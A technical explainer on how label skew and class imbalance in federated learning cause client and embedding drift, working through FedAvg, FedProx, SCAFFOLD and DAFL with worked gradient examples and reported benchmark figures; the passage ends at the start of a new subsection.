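# How class imbalance and non-IID client data distort embeddings in federated learning, and how the drift accumulates across rounds

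## Federated training, skewed labels and embeddings

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or watches. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server collects and averages the copies. No client uploads its raw records, which is the main attraction for anyone who handles private data.

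The trouble is that clients rarely see the same things. Nair, Jagadeesh and Datta (2026), in *Fast Convergence through Distributed Augmentation for Class-Imbalanced Federated Learning*, give the example of smartwatches that record electrocardiograms. Their wearers have different heart conditions, so a disease may be rare on one watch and absent from the next. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FedWCM*, describe something similar in health monitoring, where sitting and walking fill the data and falls hardly appear. A model that such devices train together tends to do badly on the rare classes, and those are often the ones it is supposed to catch. In one test by Nair and colleagues, on eight classes of photographs, the commonest class had 4,904 training images and the rarest had 20. Plain averaging gave a model with an F1 score of 0.001 on the rarest class. (F1 combines the share of a class's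 examples that a model finds with the share of its detections that are right; it runs from 0 to 1.)

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg). Below, w denotes the model's parameters, n_k the number of examples on client k, and n the total across all clients. One round goes as follows.

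1. The server broadcasts the current global model w to the clients, or to a random sample of them.
2. Each client takes E local steps. In a step it picks a small batch of its own examples, computes the gradient g of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves its parameters a little the other way: w_k ← w_k − ηg, where η is the learning rate.
3. The clients send their models back, and the server forms the weighted average w ← Σ_k (n_k/n) w_k. The next round starts from this average.

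E can be misread, because McMahan and colleagues use it for the number of full passes over a client's data, which can amount to hundreds of steps.

If each client takes a single local step using all its data, the weighted average of the clients' gradients equals the gradient on the pooled data, so the server gets the same model as it would from central training. Taking more local steps reduces communication, but from the second step on, each client computes its gradient at a different point, because its earlier steps have moved its model towards the optimum for its own data. This movement is called client drift.

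Averaging model parameters does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points, and the averaged model performed poorly. When they started both models from the same parameters and trained them on different data, the averaged model performed better than either one. In federated training, the server's broadcast gives clients this common starting point in every round.

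Their experiments also gave an early measure of how much label differences slow training. They divided MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, among 100 clients with 600 images each. With a random division, a small convolutional network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds of 300 local steps. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, it took 229 rounds with the same settings. With only one full-batch step per round, the network needed 626 rounds on the random division and 483 on the two-digit division. The extra local steps therefore cut communication about 31-fold in the first case but only about twofold in the second.

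### Encoder, embedding and classifier

For the question of what label differences do inside a model, it helps to cut the network in two, as Fang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Aware Federated Learning*, do. Every layer but the last forms the encoder. It turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector h, the embedding. The last layer is a linear classifier with one weight vector φ_c for each class c. Leaving out the constant bias term, the classifier's score for a class is the inner product z_c = φ_c · h, which is large when the embedding points the same way as the class's vector. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

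p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which equals −log p_y for an example with true label y. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The loss is then 0.13 if the example belongs to the higher-scoring class and 2.13 if it belongs to the other. The gradient of this loss reaches the classifier vectors and, through h, the encoder, so skewed labels can affect either.

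Many optimisers also use momentum. They keep a buffer m, a running sum of past gradients, and step along the buffer instead of the latest gradient:

m ← μm + g, then w ← w − ηm

The decay rate μ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. If the gradient g stays the same, the momentum buffer grows towards g/(1 − μ), which is ten times g at μ = 0.9. Gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel. Clients can keep a buffer during their local steps, and the server can keep one across rounds. In both cases, if skewed data biases the gradients in some direction, the buffer carries that bias into later updates.

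### How clients differ, and how experiments imitate it

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes independently from one distribution. Client data break this condition in several ways. The inputs can be skewed, as when people write the same digit with different slants. Some clients hold far more data than others. The same label can go with different inputs in different places, as when a street looks different in snow, and two clients may label the same input differently. Fang and colleagues add unequal participation, which biases the server's average towards clients that report often. Most research on drifting embeddings, though, concerns label skew, in which a client's class proportions differ from those of all clients pooled.

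Datasets with real clients are scarce, so researchers usually cut up a central one. The common recipe comes from Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. For each client they draw a vector q of class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of proportions that sum to one:

q ~ Dir(αp)

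Here p is the target class distribution, and α controls the skew. Each client's class mix approaches p as α grows and narrows to a single class as α approaches zero. Hsu and colleagues gave 100 clients 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for central training. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) shows a ten-class dataset split across thirty clients, with even classes at α = 1000 and some classes missing from some clients at α = 0.03.

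The same α can produce different amounts of skew, depending on how a paper samples client data. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, draws each client's class mix from Dir(α·1), which gives every class a parameter of α. With ten equally common classes, the method of Hsu and colleagues gives each class only α/10, so an α of 0.5 in the fine-tuning study corresponds to 5 in theirs. In *FedLTLib*, a benchmark for federated learning with rare classes, Lin and Wang (2026) instead draw how each class is divided among clients, so clients differ in size as well as class mix.

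Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, call the Dirichlet split a one-dimensional proxy for the differences between real clients. They divided Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image set, among ten clients, once with a Dirichlet split of the labels at α = 0.1 and once by clusters of visually similar images. The clients' label mixes diverged about equally, with scores of 0.57 for the label split and 0.66 for the visual one, but their images differed much more in the visual split. A standard distance between the clients' image features was 146 for the visual split, 39 for the label split and 6.6 for a random split. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, adds that training often converges faster and more smoothly on a fixed-α split than in a real deployment, where client sizes and participation also vary. Success on a Dirichlet split is therefore decent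 evidence that a method handles label skew, but rather weak evidence that it handles anything else.

### Label skew and global class imbalance

A class can be rare on one client because its examples are on other clients, or because there are few of them anywhere. The usual measure of rarity in the pooled data is the imbalance factor, the size of the rarest class divided by the size of the most common class. It equals 1 for balanced data and falls as the imbalance grows. Lin and Wang invert the ratio, so their factor of 100 is 0.01 on this scale. Li and colleagues give the same formula as Lin and Wang but use values such as 0.1 and 0.01, which are possible only if the rarest class is divided by the most common.

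Lin and Wang build an imbalanced dataset by making each class a constant fraction of the size of the one before, about 60% for ten classes and an imbalance factor of 0.01. With α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, FedAvg scored 84.5% at an imbalance factor of 0.1, 72.2% at 0.02 and 64.3% at 0.01. Some of that drop may come from having less data. If the largest class keeps its 5,000 images, the training set shrinks from about 20,400 images at a factor of 0.1 to about 12,400 at 0.01.

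Neither α nor the imbalance factor describes a given set of clients completely. Nair and colleagues use two measures that do the job better. Let π_k be the vector of class proportions on client k, π the same vector for the pooled data, and C the number of classes. Then

I = Σ_k (n_k/n) ‖π_k − π‖²

J = Σ_c (π(c) − 1/C)²

I is the mean squared distance of the clients' class proportions from the pooled proportions, so it measures label skew. J is the squared distance of the pooled proportions from a uniform mix, so it measures global class imbalance. An example with two clients of equal size and two classes is enough to show that I and J are separate quantities.

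| Client 1 | Client 2 | Pooled | I | J | Imbalance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 0.32 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 90/10 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 70/30 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

In the top row, the two clients have opposite class imbalances, but the pooled data are balanced. In the middle row, both clients are short of the same class. Client 1 holds identical data in all three rows, so its data alone cannot distinguish them. The algebraic reason is that the weighted mean of the clients' distances from a uniform mix equals I + J.

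The measure I also makes α easier to interpret. With C equally common classes and many clients, the recipe of Hsu and colleagues gives an expected I of (1 − 1/C)/(α + 1). For ten classes and α = 0.5, this is 0.6, whereas the fine-tuning study's convention gives 0.15 for the same α. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) uses an earlier measure that averages absolute differences instead of squared ones and ranges from 0 to 2. The squared form has the advantage of appearing directly in a bound on how fast FedAvg converges.

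Two of the datasets in Nair and colleagues allow a nearly controlled comparison. Both have the same class totals, 6,816 images in all, and therefore the same J of 0.41. In one, all clients have nearly the same class mix (I = 0.0002), while in the other, most clients hold mainly one class (I = 0.40). With no correction for imbalance, accuracy on a balanced test set was 53.5% with similar clients and 21.8% with skewed ones. The F1 score of the rarest class was close to zero in both. Global imbalance was apparently enough to make the model fail on the rarest class, and skew then made it worse on the others. The comparison is imperfect because one client in the skewed dataset holds 4,901 of the images, while the clients in the other dataset are similar in size.

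### Embedding drift

Embedding drift is the change in an input's embedding caused by skewed client data or by aggregation. It is also called feature drift or representation drift, and papers don't all measure it from the same reference point. Fang and colleagues define it as the gap between an embedding h and an optimal embedding h*. Because h* can't be observed, their analysis compares a real system with a hypothetical one in which every client has balanced data and joins every round. In *FedProIn* (2026), a method for medical images, the term means that different clients' models map images to different regions of the embedding space. *FedCKA* (2026), on 3D perception for driving, compares a client's layers after local training with those of the previous global model.

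Whatever the reference, both encoders have to process the same inputs. For instance, an encoder might place every example of class A at (1, 0) and every example of class B at (0, 1), and two clients with A/B mixes of 90/10 and 10/90 might hold identical copies of it. The mean embeddings of their own data would be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are 1.13 apart only because the clients' label mixes differ.

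Rotation can mislead in a similar way. If an encoder's output turns by some rotation R, and the classifier vectors turn with it, every score stays the same, because (Rφ_c) · (Rh) = φ_c · h. Each coordinate of the embedding can therefore change a great deal without changing any prediction. Many studies therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which computes the similarity between every pair of inputs in a fixed set under each encoder, then compares the two tables of similarities. Rotation and uniform rescaling leave the result unchanged. A value of 1 means that the encoders agree up to those changes, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

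*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), which studied a single network learning tasks in sequence, without federation, found that much of the drift in the network's last stage roughly preserved the pairwise geometry of the test inputs. But federated clients can differ by more than a rotation. *FedRio* (2026), a system for detecting automated social-media accounts, ran all its clients' encoders on the same held-out accounts. With its alignment term switched off, the CKA between pairs of clients ranged from 0.56 to 0.83 across two datasets and four values of α. CKA did not fall steadily as skew increased. On one dataset it was 0.60 at α = 1 and 0.83 at the more skewed α = 0.05.

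*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that lower CKA similarity does not necessarily mean worse performance. High similarity can also mislead, because CKA ignores rotations of the embedding space, and a rotation that is harmless within one model may do harm when a server averages models. Suppose the encoder ends in a linear layer, and two clients' models are identical except that every weight in that layer and in the classifier has the opposite sign. The two models make identical predictions and their CKA is 1, but the average of their weights in those layers is zero. A complete reversal is unlikely within one round because the clients start from the same broadcast model, but smaller mismatches of the same kind would still distort the averaged model, and CKA would not detect them.

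## Why skewed labels send client gradients in different directions

Client drift starts with differences between the clients' gradients. At the start of a round, all clients hold the same broadcast model, but their gradients differ because each client computes its gradient on its own examples. Nair and colleagues use a few lines of algebra to split this difference exactly into a part due to class proportions and a part due to everything else.

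### The gap between a client's gradient and the global one

Let F_kc(w) be the average loss on client k's examples of class c. The client's whole loss is the average of these class losses, weighted by its class proportions:

F_k(w) = Σ_c π_k(c) F_kc(w)

The pooled loss has the same form, F(w) = Σ_c π(c) F̄_c(w), where F̄_c is the average loss over all clients' examples of class c. Now take gradients, subtract, and add and subtract Σ_c π_k(c)∇F̄_c. This gives

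∇F_k − ∇F = Σ_c (π_k(c) − π(c)) ∇F̄_c + Σ_c π_k(c) (∇F_kc − ∇F̄_c)

We call the left-hand sum the label term and the right-hand sum the appearance term. The label term is zero if the client has the same class mix as the pool. The appearance term is zero if each class has the same average gradient on the client as in the pool. It grows when a class looks different from one client to the next, or when a client has too few examples of a class to represent it well.

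The differences π_k(c) − π(c) sum to zero across classes, so anything the class gradients have in common cancels out of the label term, leaving only the differences between them. For two clients of equal size with A/B mixes of 90/10 and 10/90, the label term is 0.4(∇F̄_A − ∇F̄_B) on the first client and the negative of that on the second. Each client's step therefore favours its more common class, to the extent that the two class gradients differ.

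The effect is easiest to see in the classifier's bias terms, the constants it adds to the class scores. Suppose an untrained network gives every class probability 1/C. One gradient step on all of client k's data then changes the bias of class c by η(π_k(c) − 1/C). The 90/10 client raises the bias of A by 0.4η and lowers that of B by the same amount, regardless of what its images contain. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (Chen and Vikalo, 2023) extends this calculation to later stages of training and uses the bias updates to estimate, on the server, how balanced each client's labels are.

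Chen and Vikalo also assume an upper bound on the squared gradient gap that decreases as a client's labels become more even. This is reasonable when the pooled data are balanced. But if the pool is split 90/10, the label term is zero for a client with the same split but not for a balanced client, so their assumption ranks the two clients in the wrong order, at least as far as labels go.

### Drift within one round

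The gaps between the client gradients and the global gradient, weighted by client size, add up to zero at the broadcast model. They may not cancel once local steps have moved the client models apart.

A model with one parameter shows how local training can move the average away from the optimum. Let two equal clients have the losses F_1 = ½(w − 3)² and F_2 = (3/2)(w + 1)², whose average is lowest at w = 0. Suppose the server broadcasts this optimum and the clients train with learning rate η = 0.1. Their first gradients are −3 and 3, so they move to 0.3 and −0.3, and their average is still 0. The gradients at these new points are −2.7 and 2.1, so the second step takes the clients to 0.57 and −0.51, with an average of 0.03. If both clients trained to convergence, they would reach 3 and −1, and the average would be 1.

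The clients' average moves away from 0 because their curvatures differ. Client 2's gradient changes three times as fast as client 1's as the parameter moves. With equal curvatures, the two clients would still drift apart, but their average would stay at 0.

Nair and colleagues derive a bound on how much such drift can slow FedAvg. For T rounds in which every client takes part, with η = 1/√(ET), they obtain, in expectation over random batches,

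(1/T) Σ_t ‖∇F(w_t)‖² = O((F(w_0) − F*)/√(ET)) + O(Lσ_g²/√(ET)) + O((E − 1)² L² (CG²I + Γ + σ²)/T)

The left side is the squared gradient of the pooled loss at the broadcast models w_t, averaged over rounds. It shrinks as training settles. F* is the lowest pooled loss, and I is the measure of label skew from the previous section. The bound rests on these assumptions:

- Every client's gradient is L-smooth: between two models it changes by at most L times their distance.
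- Batch gradients are right on average, with a variance of at most σ² and independent noise across clients. (σ_g² is σ² Σ_k (n_k/n)², the noise left after averaging.)
- The gradient ∇F̄_c has a length of at most G, for every class and every w.
- The squared length of the appearance term on client k is at most Γ_k², and Γ is the average of these limits, weighted by client size.
- T is greater than 100L²E.

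CG²I comes from the label term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of that term is at most Σ_c (π_k(c) − π(c))² times the sum of C squared gradient lengths, each at most G². Averaging the sum of squared differences over clients gives I.

The factor (E − 1)² comes from the local steps after the first. A client takes its first step at the broadcast model, so that step adds no drift error. Each of the other E − 1 gradients is off by at most L times the distance the client has moved, and squaring the sum of these errors gives (E − 1)². The distance also grows with the number of steps, which contributes another factor of E², but dividing by the progress made in E steps removes one factor of E, and the choice of learning rate removes the other. With one local step, the drift term is zero even when labels are skewed. Going from 2 local steps to 11 multiplies the term by 100.

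### What the bound cannot show about a real network

An upper bound can be far above the actual value. McMahan and colleagues' digit network took 229 rounds of 300 local steps on the two-digit data split. For E = 300, the bound applies only after 30,000L² rounds, so it covers that run only if L is below about 0.09. Nair and colleagues treat L and G as unknown constants.

Some of the assumptions also fail for ordinary networks. The common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, makes gradients jump, so no L holds everywhere. The gradient for one layer scales with the weights of the others, so no finite G holds for every w. Assuming the same E for every client is also a simplification. In the heavily skewed dataset of Nair and colleagues, two passes in batches of 64 take 2 local steps on the smallest client and 154 on the largest.

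For rare classes, it matters more that the left side of the bound concerns the pooled loss. The measure J of global class imbalance does not appear in the bound. A model can converge while ignoring a class that makes up 0.3% of the pool, and the bound would not reflect this or any change in the embeddings.

Direct measurement gives some idea of the slack. *SpecGradFilter* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared distance of client gradients from their average while a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The total grew about 2.55-fold as α fell from 100 to 0.1. The expected value of I grows at least 90-fold over that range, whichever Dirichlet convention one uses. Noise from batches and small client datasets, also present at α = 100, probably explains much of the discrepancy.

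*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) proves that drift can slow FedAvg even with full batches and every client taking part. For any E of 2 or more, there are smooth, bowl-shaped losses on which FedAvg's excess loss after T rounds is at least of order 1/T² times the squared dissimilarity of the client gradients. Because this is a lower bound, the slowdown is not just an artefact of loose upper bounds. The result doesn't measure how much drift slows any particular network.

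### An early measurement of diverging weights

The link between label proportions and drift goes back to *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018). They divided each of three datasets evenly among ten clients in three ways, giving every client a random sample, two classes or one class. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 100, FedAvg reached 80.8% accuracy with random samples, 67.0% with two classes per client and 43.9% with one, compared with 81.5% for central training. With batches of 10, the drop in accuracy for single-class clients grew to 51 points on CIFAR-10. It was 55 points on a set of spoken keywords but only 11 on handwritten digits.

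To explain the losses they compared FedAvg with central training from the same starting weights, using

weight divergence = ‖w_FedAvg − w_central‖ / ‖w_central‖

They then varied the label skew in eight steps, measuring it as Σ_c |π_k(c) − π(c)|, which they call the earth mover's distance. The divergence of every layer after one round rose with this distance, most of all in the first convolutional layer and the last layer, the classifier. Accuracy fell slowly and then steeply. On CIFAR-10 it was 81.0% at a distance of 0, 73.8% at 1.44, 54.4% at 1.764 and 44.0% at 1.8, the maximum distance for ten equally common classes.

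Accuracy falls most steeply when skew is extreme, so reducing that skew slightly should raise accuracy a lot. Zhao and colleagues did this by giving the clients a shared, balanced set of images, and accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points when each client's own data contained only one class. They describe the amount each client received as 5% of the total data, which, with ten clients, is half as many images as each client already had. The method also requires images that someone is free to share.

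### FedProx: a penalty on distance

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, which leaves the data alone and restrains the clients. In round t, client k minimises

F_k(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

where w_t is the broadcast model. (The paper writes μ for λ.) The penalty adds λ(w − w_t) to each gradient, a pull back to the starting point that gets stronger with distance. In the one-parameter example with λ = 1, clients that train to the end stop at 1.5 and −0.75 instead of 3 and −1. Their average is 0.375 instead of 1.

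The FedProx penalty is zero at the broadcast model, so the first gradients are still −3 and 3. FedProx limits how far a client moves in the wrong direction but doesn't correct the direction. It also restricts useful movement, so λ has to be tuned. It adds little overhead, because clients send nothing extra and only have to keep a copy of the broadcast model during local training.

The FedProx paper reports an average accuracy gain of 22 points over FedAvg in "highly heterogeneous" settings, where 90% of the selected devices were too slow to finish their local work. FedAvg dropped these devices while FedProx used their partial updates, so the gain is weak evidence that the penalty corrects label skew. In the paper's other experiments, without slow devices, training was steadier with a positive λ. The paper acknowledges that its convergence theorem doesn't show an advantage over ordinary distributed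 training without local steps.

### SCAFFOLD: a correction to direction

SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, changes the direction. Each client keeps a vector c_k, its control variate, which estimates its own gradient. The server keeps the average c of these vectors and broadcasts it with the model. A local step becomes

w_k ← w_k − η(g_k(w_k) − c_k + c)

The client subtracts its usual gradient, c_k, and adds the usual gradient across all clients, c. If c_k equals ∇F_k and c equals ∇F at the broadcast model, this removes both the label term and the appearance term of the gap at that model. In the one-parameter example, c_1 = −3, c_2 = 3 and c = 0. Both corrected gradients are zero at w = 0, so the clients stay at the optimum. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal control variate as the one that makes every client's corrected gradient zero at the shared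 optimum.

In practice the vectors are estimates. After its local steps a client can recompute its gradient at the broadcast model, which takes another pass over its data, or use

c_k ← c_k − c + (w_t − w_k)/(Eη)

which works out to the average of the gradients it has just computed. Either way the client uses the new c_k only when it next takes part, by which time the model has moved. Clients must also store c_k between rounds, which is awkward when millions of phones each join once or twice.

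Karimireddy and colleagues tested the idea with logistic regression on handwritten characters, sorted by label across 100 clients. With 5 local steps per round, FedAvg needed 258 rounds to reach 50% accuracy and SCAFFOLD needed 77. With 100 local steps, FedAvg had still not reached 50% after 1,000 rounds, while SCAFFOLD took 266. When the data was divided randomly, both methods needed only 4 rounds with 100 local steps. On the sorted data, FedProx with λ fixed at 1 failed to reach 50% within 1,000 rounds at any number of local steps, though tuning λ might have helped.

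Results on deeper networks are much less clear. Yuan and colleagues tuned every method separately for each dataset. *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (Lee, Khazaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison. Both comparisons used 100 clients, with ten active per round. The table gives accuracy in per cent at α = 0.1.

| Comparison | Dataset | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
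|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 56.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 28.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 25.8 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | SVHN (house numbers) | 87.1 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.5 | 83.2 | 84.1 |

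FedProx performs about the same as FedAvg throughout. On CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD beats FedAvg by four points in one study and trails it by two in the other. The studies used the same nominal α but different networks. At the milder α = 0.6, SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg by 1.2 to 4.7 points on all three of Yuan and colleagues' datasets. Stale control variates may partly explain its weaker results at α = 0.1. With ten of 100 clients active, each client participates about once every ten rounds, and heavy skew probably makes the model fluctuate more between those rounds.

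In Lee and colleagues' tests, SCAFFOLD doubled communication, from 42.6 to 85.3 megabytes per round on CIFAR-10, and its local computation took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as FedAvg's. A better method also seems possible. Yuan and colleagues' method treats each layer's gradient as a signal and removes the lowest 5% of its frequencies, where the differences between clients were concentrated. It reached 78.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, about 20 points above FedAvg.

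### DAFL: less skew at the source

*OvA-LP* (Park, Yeo and Lee, 2025) objects that FedProx and SCAFFOLD correct drift only after it has appeared. This is a little unfair, since both act during local training, but neither changes the class proportions behind the label term. DAFL, the method Nair and colleagues built on their bound, changes them by having clients add altered copies of their own images.

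Clients first send the server their class counts. The server then decides how many images of each class each client should add, weighing the time spent making them against an estimate of training time:

estimated training time ∝ (1 + (E − 1)²L²CG²I) × (images on the largest client)

Extra images lower I but lengthen each round. A greedy search first adds images where they reduce J most, until J is at most 0.001. It then adds images wherever they reduce the estimated total time. The clients create these images by rotation and mirroring, then train with ordinary FedAvg.

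Nair and colleagues tested DAFL on eight classes of CIFAR-10 with eight clients. Each cell below shows the result without correction, then with DAFL.

| I | J | F1 of rarest class | Accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.41 | 0.008 → 0.160 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 1,058 → 2,454 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.001 → 0.183 | 21.8 → 40.6 | 900 → 188 |
| 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.896 → 0.856 | 69.0 → 68.9 | 1,225 → 546 |
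| 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.390 → 0.436 | 57.9 → 54.4 | 3,179 → 879 |

The results fit the theory fairly well. DAFL shortened training where skew was high and improved results on the rarest class where global imbalance was high. Where there was almost no skew to remove, it only slowed training. The server's search added 25 to 56 seconds. On the dataset in the second row, FedProx reached 29.3% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.002 on the rarest class, as expected of a method that adds no examples. Balancing every client completely also did worse than DAFL on that class, with an F1 of 0.005, even though it added 35,571 images and DAFL added only 24,913. Nair and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to near-duplicates.

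An F1 of 0.183 is still poor, and the tests were small, with full participation and three random seeds. Training stopped when the training loss flattened, so finishing sooner doesn't mean a method reached an equally good model. DAFL's planner also sets the unknown L²CG² to 1, and every client has to share its class counts with the server, which some may want to keep private.

A client with no images of a class has nothing to rotate, and the tests don't cover this case because every client in all six datasets has at least one image of every class. A client that turns one photograph into hundreds corrects its class proportions but gives that photograph far more weight. The label term of its gradient shrinks, but the appearance term, which the planner leaves out of its estimate, may grow.

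## How a client's labels move its embeddings and classifier

The label term describes how skewed class proportions affect a client's whole gradient. Splitting that gradient between the encoder and the classifier shows that the client's labels change its classifier vectors, which then pull the embeddings in new directions.

### The two gradients

In terms of the class scores, the cross-entropy loss for an example with embedding h and label y is

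ℓ = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to a single score is ∂ℓ/∂z_c = p_c − 1[y = c], where 1[y = c] equals 1 if the example belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. All the scores depend on h, through z_c = φ_c · h, so the chain rule gives a sum over classes:

∂ℓ/∂h = Σ_c (p_c − 1[y = c]) φ_c = Σ_c p_c φ_c − φ_y

A step against this gradient moves h towards its own class's classifier vector and away from the average of all the classifier vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities.

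A classifier vector φ_c affects only the score of class c, but it does so for every example. If L is the summed loss of a batch, then

∂L/∂φ_c = Σ_i (p_ic − 1[y_i = c]) h_i

A step against this gradient adds η(1 − p_ic)h_i to class c's classifier weights for each example of class c and subtracts ηp_ic h_i for each example of any other class. *MAP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls these two effects pulling and pushing.

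An optimiser can change φ_c directly, but it can't do the same to h, which is an output and not a parameter. Embeddings move only because the encoder's parameters move. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of h(x) with respect to those parameters. One small step of plain gradient descent then changes the embedding of any input x by about

Δh(x) ≈ −η Σ_i J(x) J(x_i)ᵀ ∂ℓ_i/∂h_i

Each example in the batch can therefore move the embedding of every other input. This includes inputs from classes that the client doesn't have.

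### Nine As, one B and no C

In this example, a batch has nine examples of class A, one of B and none of C, and the model gives each class a probability of 1/3 on every example. The mean embedding of the nine A examples is h_A, and the embedding of the B example is h_B. One step changes the classifier vectors as follows.

| Vector | Pull from its own class | Push from other classes | Change, divided by η |
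|---|---|---|---|
| φ_A | 6h_A | (1/3)h_B | 6h_A − (1/3)h_B |
| φ_B | (2/3)h_B | 3h_A | (2/3)h_B − 3h_A |
| φ_C | none | 3h_A + (1/3)h_B | −3h_A − (1/3)h_B |

With no examples of C in the batch, φ_C only moves away from the embeddings the batch contains. The B examples pull φ_B toward their embeddings, but the push from the A examples has 4.5 times the weight of that pull.

How much this harms B depends on how much the embeddings overlap. Suppose both have length 1, and let s = h_A · h_B be the cosine of the angle between them. The step changes the B example's score for its own class by η(2/3 − 3s), so the score falls if s is above 2/9. Its score for A minus its score for B changes by η(9s − 1). If the two scores were equal before the step, the model now misclassifies the B example as A if s is above 1/9, the ratio of the two class counts. Many encoders end in a ReLU, which leaves no negative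 coordinates, so s can't be negative and may well be above these thresholds.

*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), the paper that introduced the method FedLC, gives a more general condition. For a common class j and a rare class r with n_j and n_r examples, it defines

D = (1 − p_r^(r)) ‖h_r‖² / (p_r^(j) h_r · h_j)

where p_r^(j) is the average probability that the model gives class r on examples of class j, and h_r and h_j are the mean embeddings. If n_j/n_r is above D, the push outweighs the pull and the rare class's score falls on its own examples. In the batch above, D is 2/s, so the condition 9 > 2/s gives the same threshold of 2/9. The formula works with class averages and ignores all other classes, so it's exact only in simple cases like this one.

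The changed vectors then act on the embeddings. Suppose that all three classifier vectors start at zero, h_A = (1, 0), h_B = (0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1. One step gives

φ_A = (0.58, −0.03), φ_B = (−0.26, 0.05), φ_C = (−0.32, −0.03)

The vectors for B and C are now almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.96, because both point away from the As. The next gradient moves the B embedding in the direction (−0.36, 0.06). This reduces its score for A, as it should, but raises its score for C slightly more than its score for B.

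A second client has one A image and nine B images, with the same encoder and the same starting classifier. After one classifier step on each client, the first client pulls an A image's embedding in the direction (0.40, −0.02), and the second pulls the same embedding in the direction (−0.17, −0.32). These directions are about 115 degrees apart. Starting the classifier at zero exaggerates the effect, because a single step can't turn a trained classifier's vectors as far. But clients usually take many steps before they send their updates to the server.

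### The split proposed by Fang and colleagues

Fang and colleagues use the embedding gradient to separate the sources of drift. Their Theorem 1 gives it, for a client that has taken e local steps in the current round, as

∂L/∂h_i = −Σ_i (1[y_i = c] − p_ic) [φ_c^(0) − η(m_c^(1) + … + m_c^(e))]

Here φ_c^(0) is the broadcast vector for class c, and m_c^(j) is the momentum buffer for that vector at local step j (the paper writes ν for m). The sum at the front of the formula depends on the labels in the batch, the broadcast vector comes from the server, and the last part adds up the client's own updates so far. Momentum gives the earliest batches the most weight in that last part.

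The published formula is wrong as a gradient because it includes only one class's vector, while the loss depends on h through the scores of all classes. For the B example above, the formula gives −(2/3)φ_B, but the full gradient is (φ_A + φ_C − 2φ_B)/3. Adding the same vector v to all three classifier vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it should leave the gradient unchanged too. The full gradient does stay the same, but the published formula changes by −(2/3)v.

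Without layers that mix examples, such as batch normalisation, the loss gradient for one embedding depends only on that embedding and its label, so it shouldn't include the sum over i either. The rest of the batch affects the embedding through the encoder's shared parameters, as in the formula for Δh(x).

A later lemma appears to contain a sign error. It correctly gives the gradient for φ_c as −Σ_i (1[y_i = c] − p_ic)h_i, but then expands it into a pull minus a push, which has the opposite sign. Subtracting the expanded version during optimisation would move φ_c away from its own class. The paper's discussion assumes that extra examples help a class, so the error is probably in the writing and not in the reasoning.

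The three-part split survives these corrections. During local training, each classifier vector is the sum of the broadcast vector and the updates u_c that the client has made to it in this round. The correct gradient is therefore

∂ℓ/∂h = Σ_c (p_c − 1[y = c]) (φ_c^(0) + u_c)

This holds for any optimiser. The three influences are not independent, because the probabilities p_c depend on both the broadcast model and the local updates. At the first local step u_c is zero, so, leaving aside batch normalisation, a given image has the same embedding gradient whichever client holds it. At that step, label skew can affect the encoder only through the number of examples of each class. From the second step on, it also acts through the classifier vectors that the client has changed.

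### Absent classes in trained networks

Clients can also lack whole classes when the data isn't split artificially. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) lists the class shares of two clients with images of skin lesions. One has 3,954 images, with 94.1% from a single class and none from two of the eight classes.

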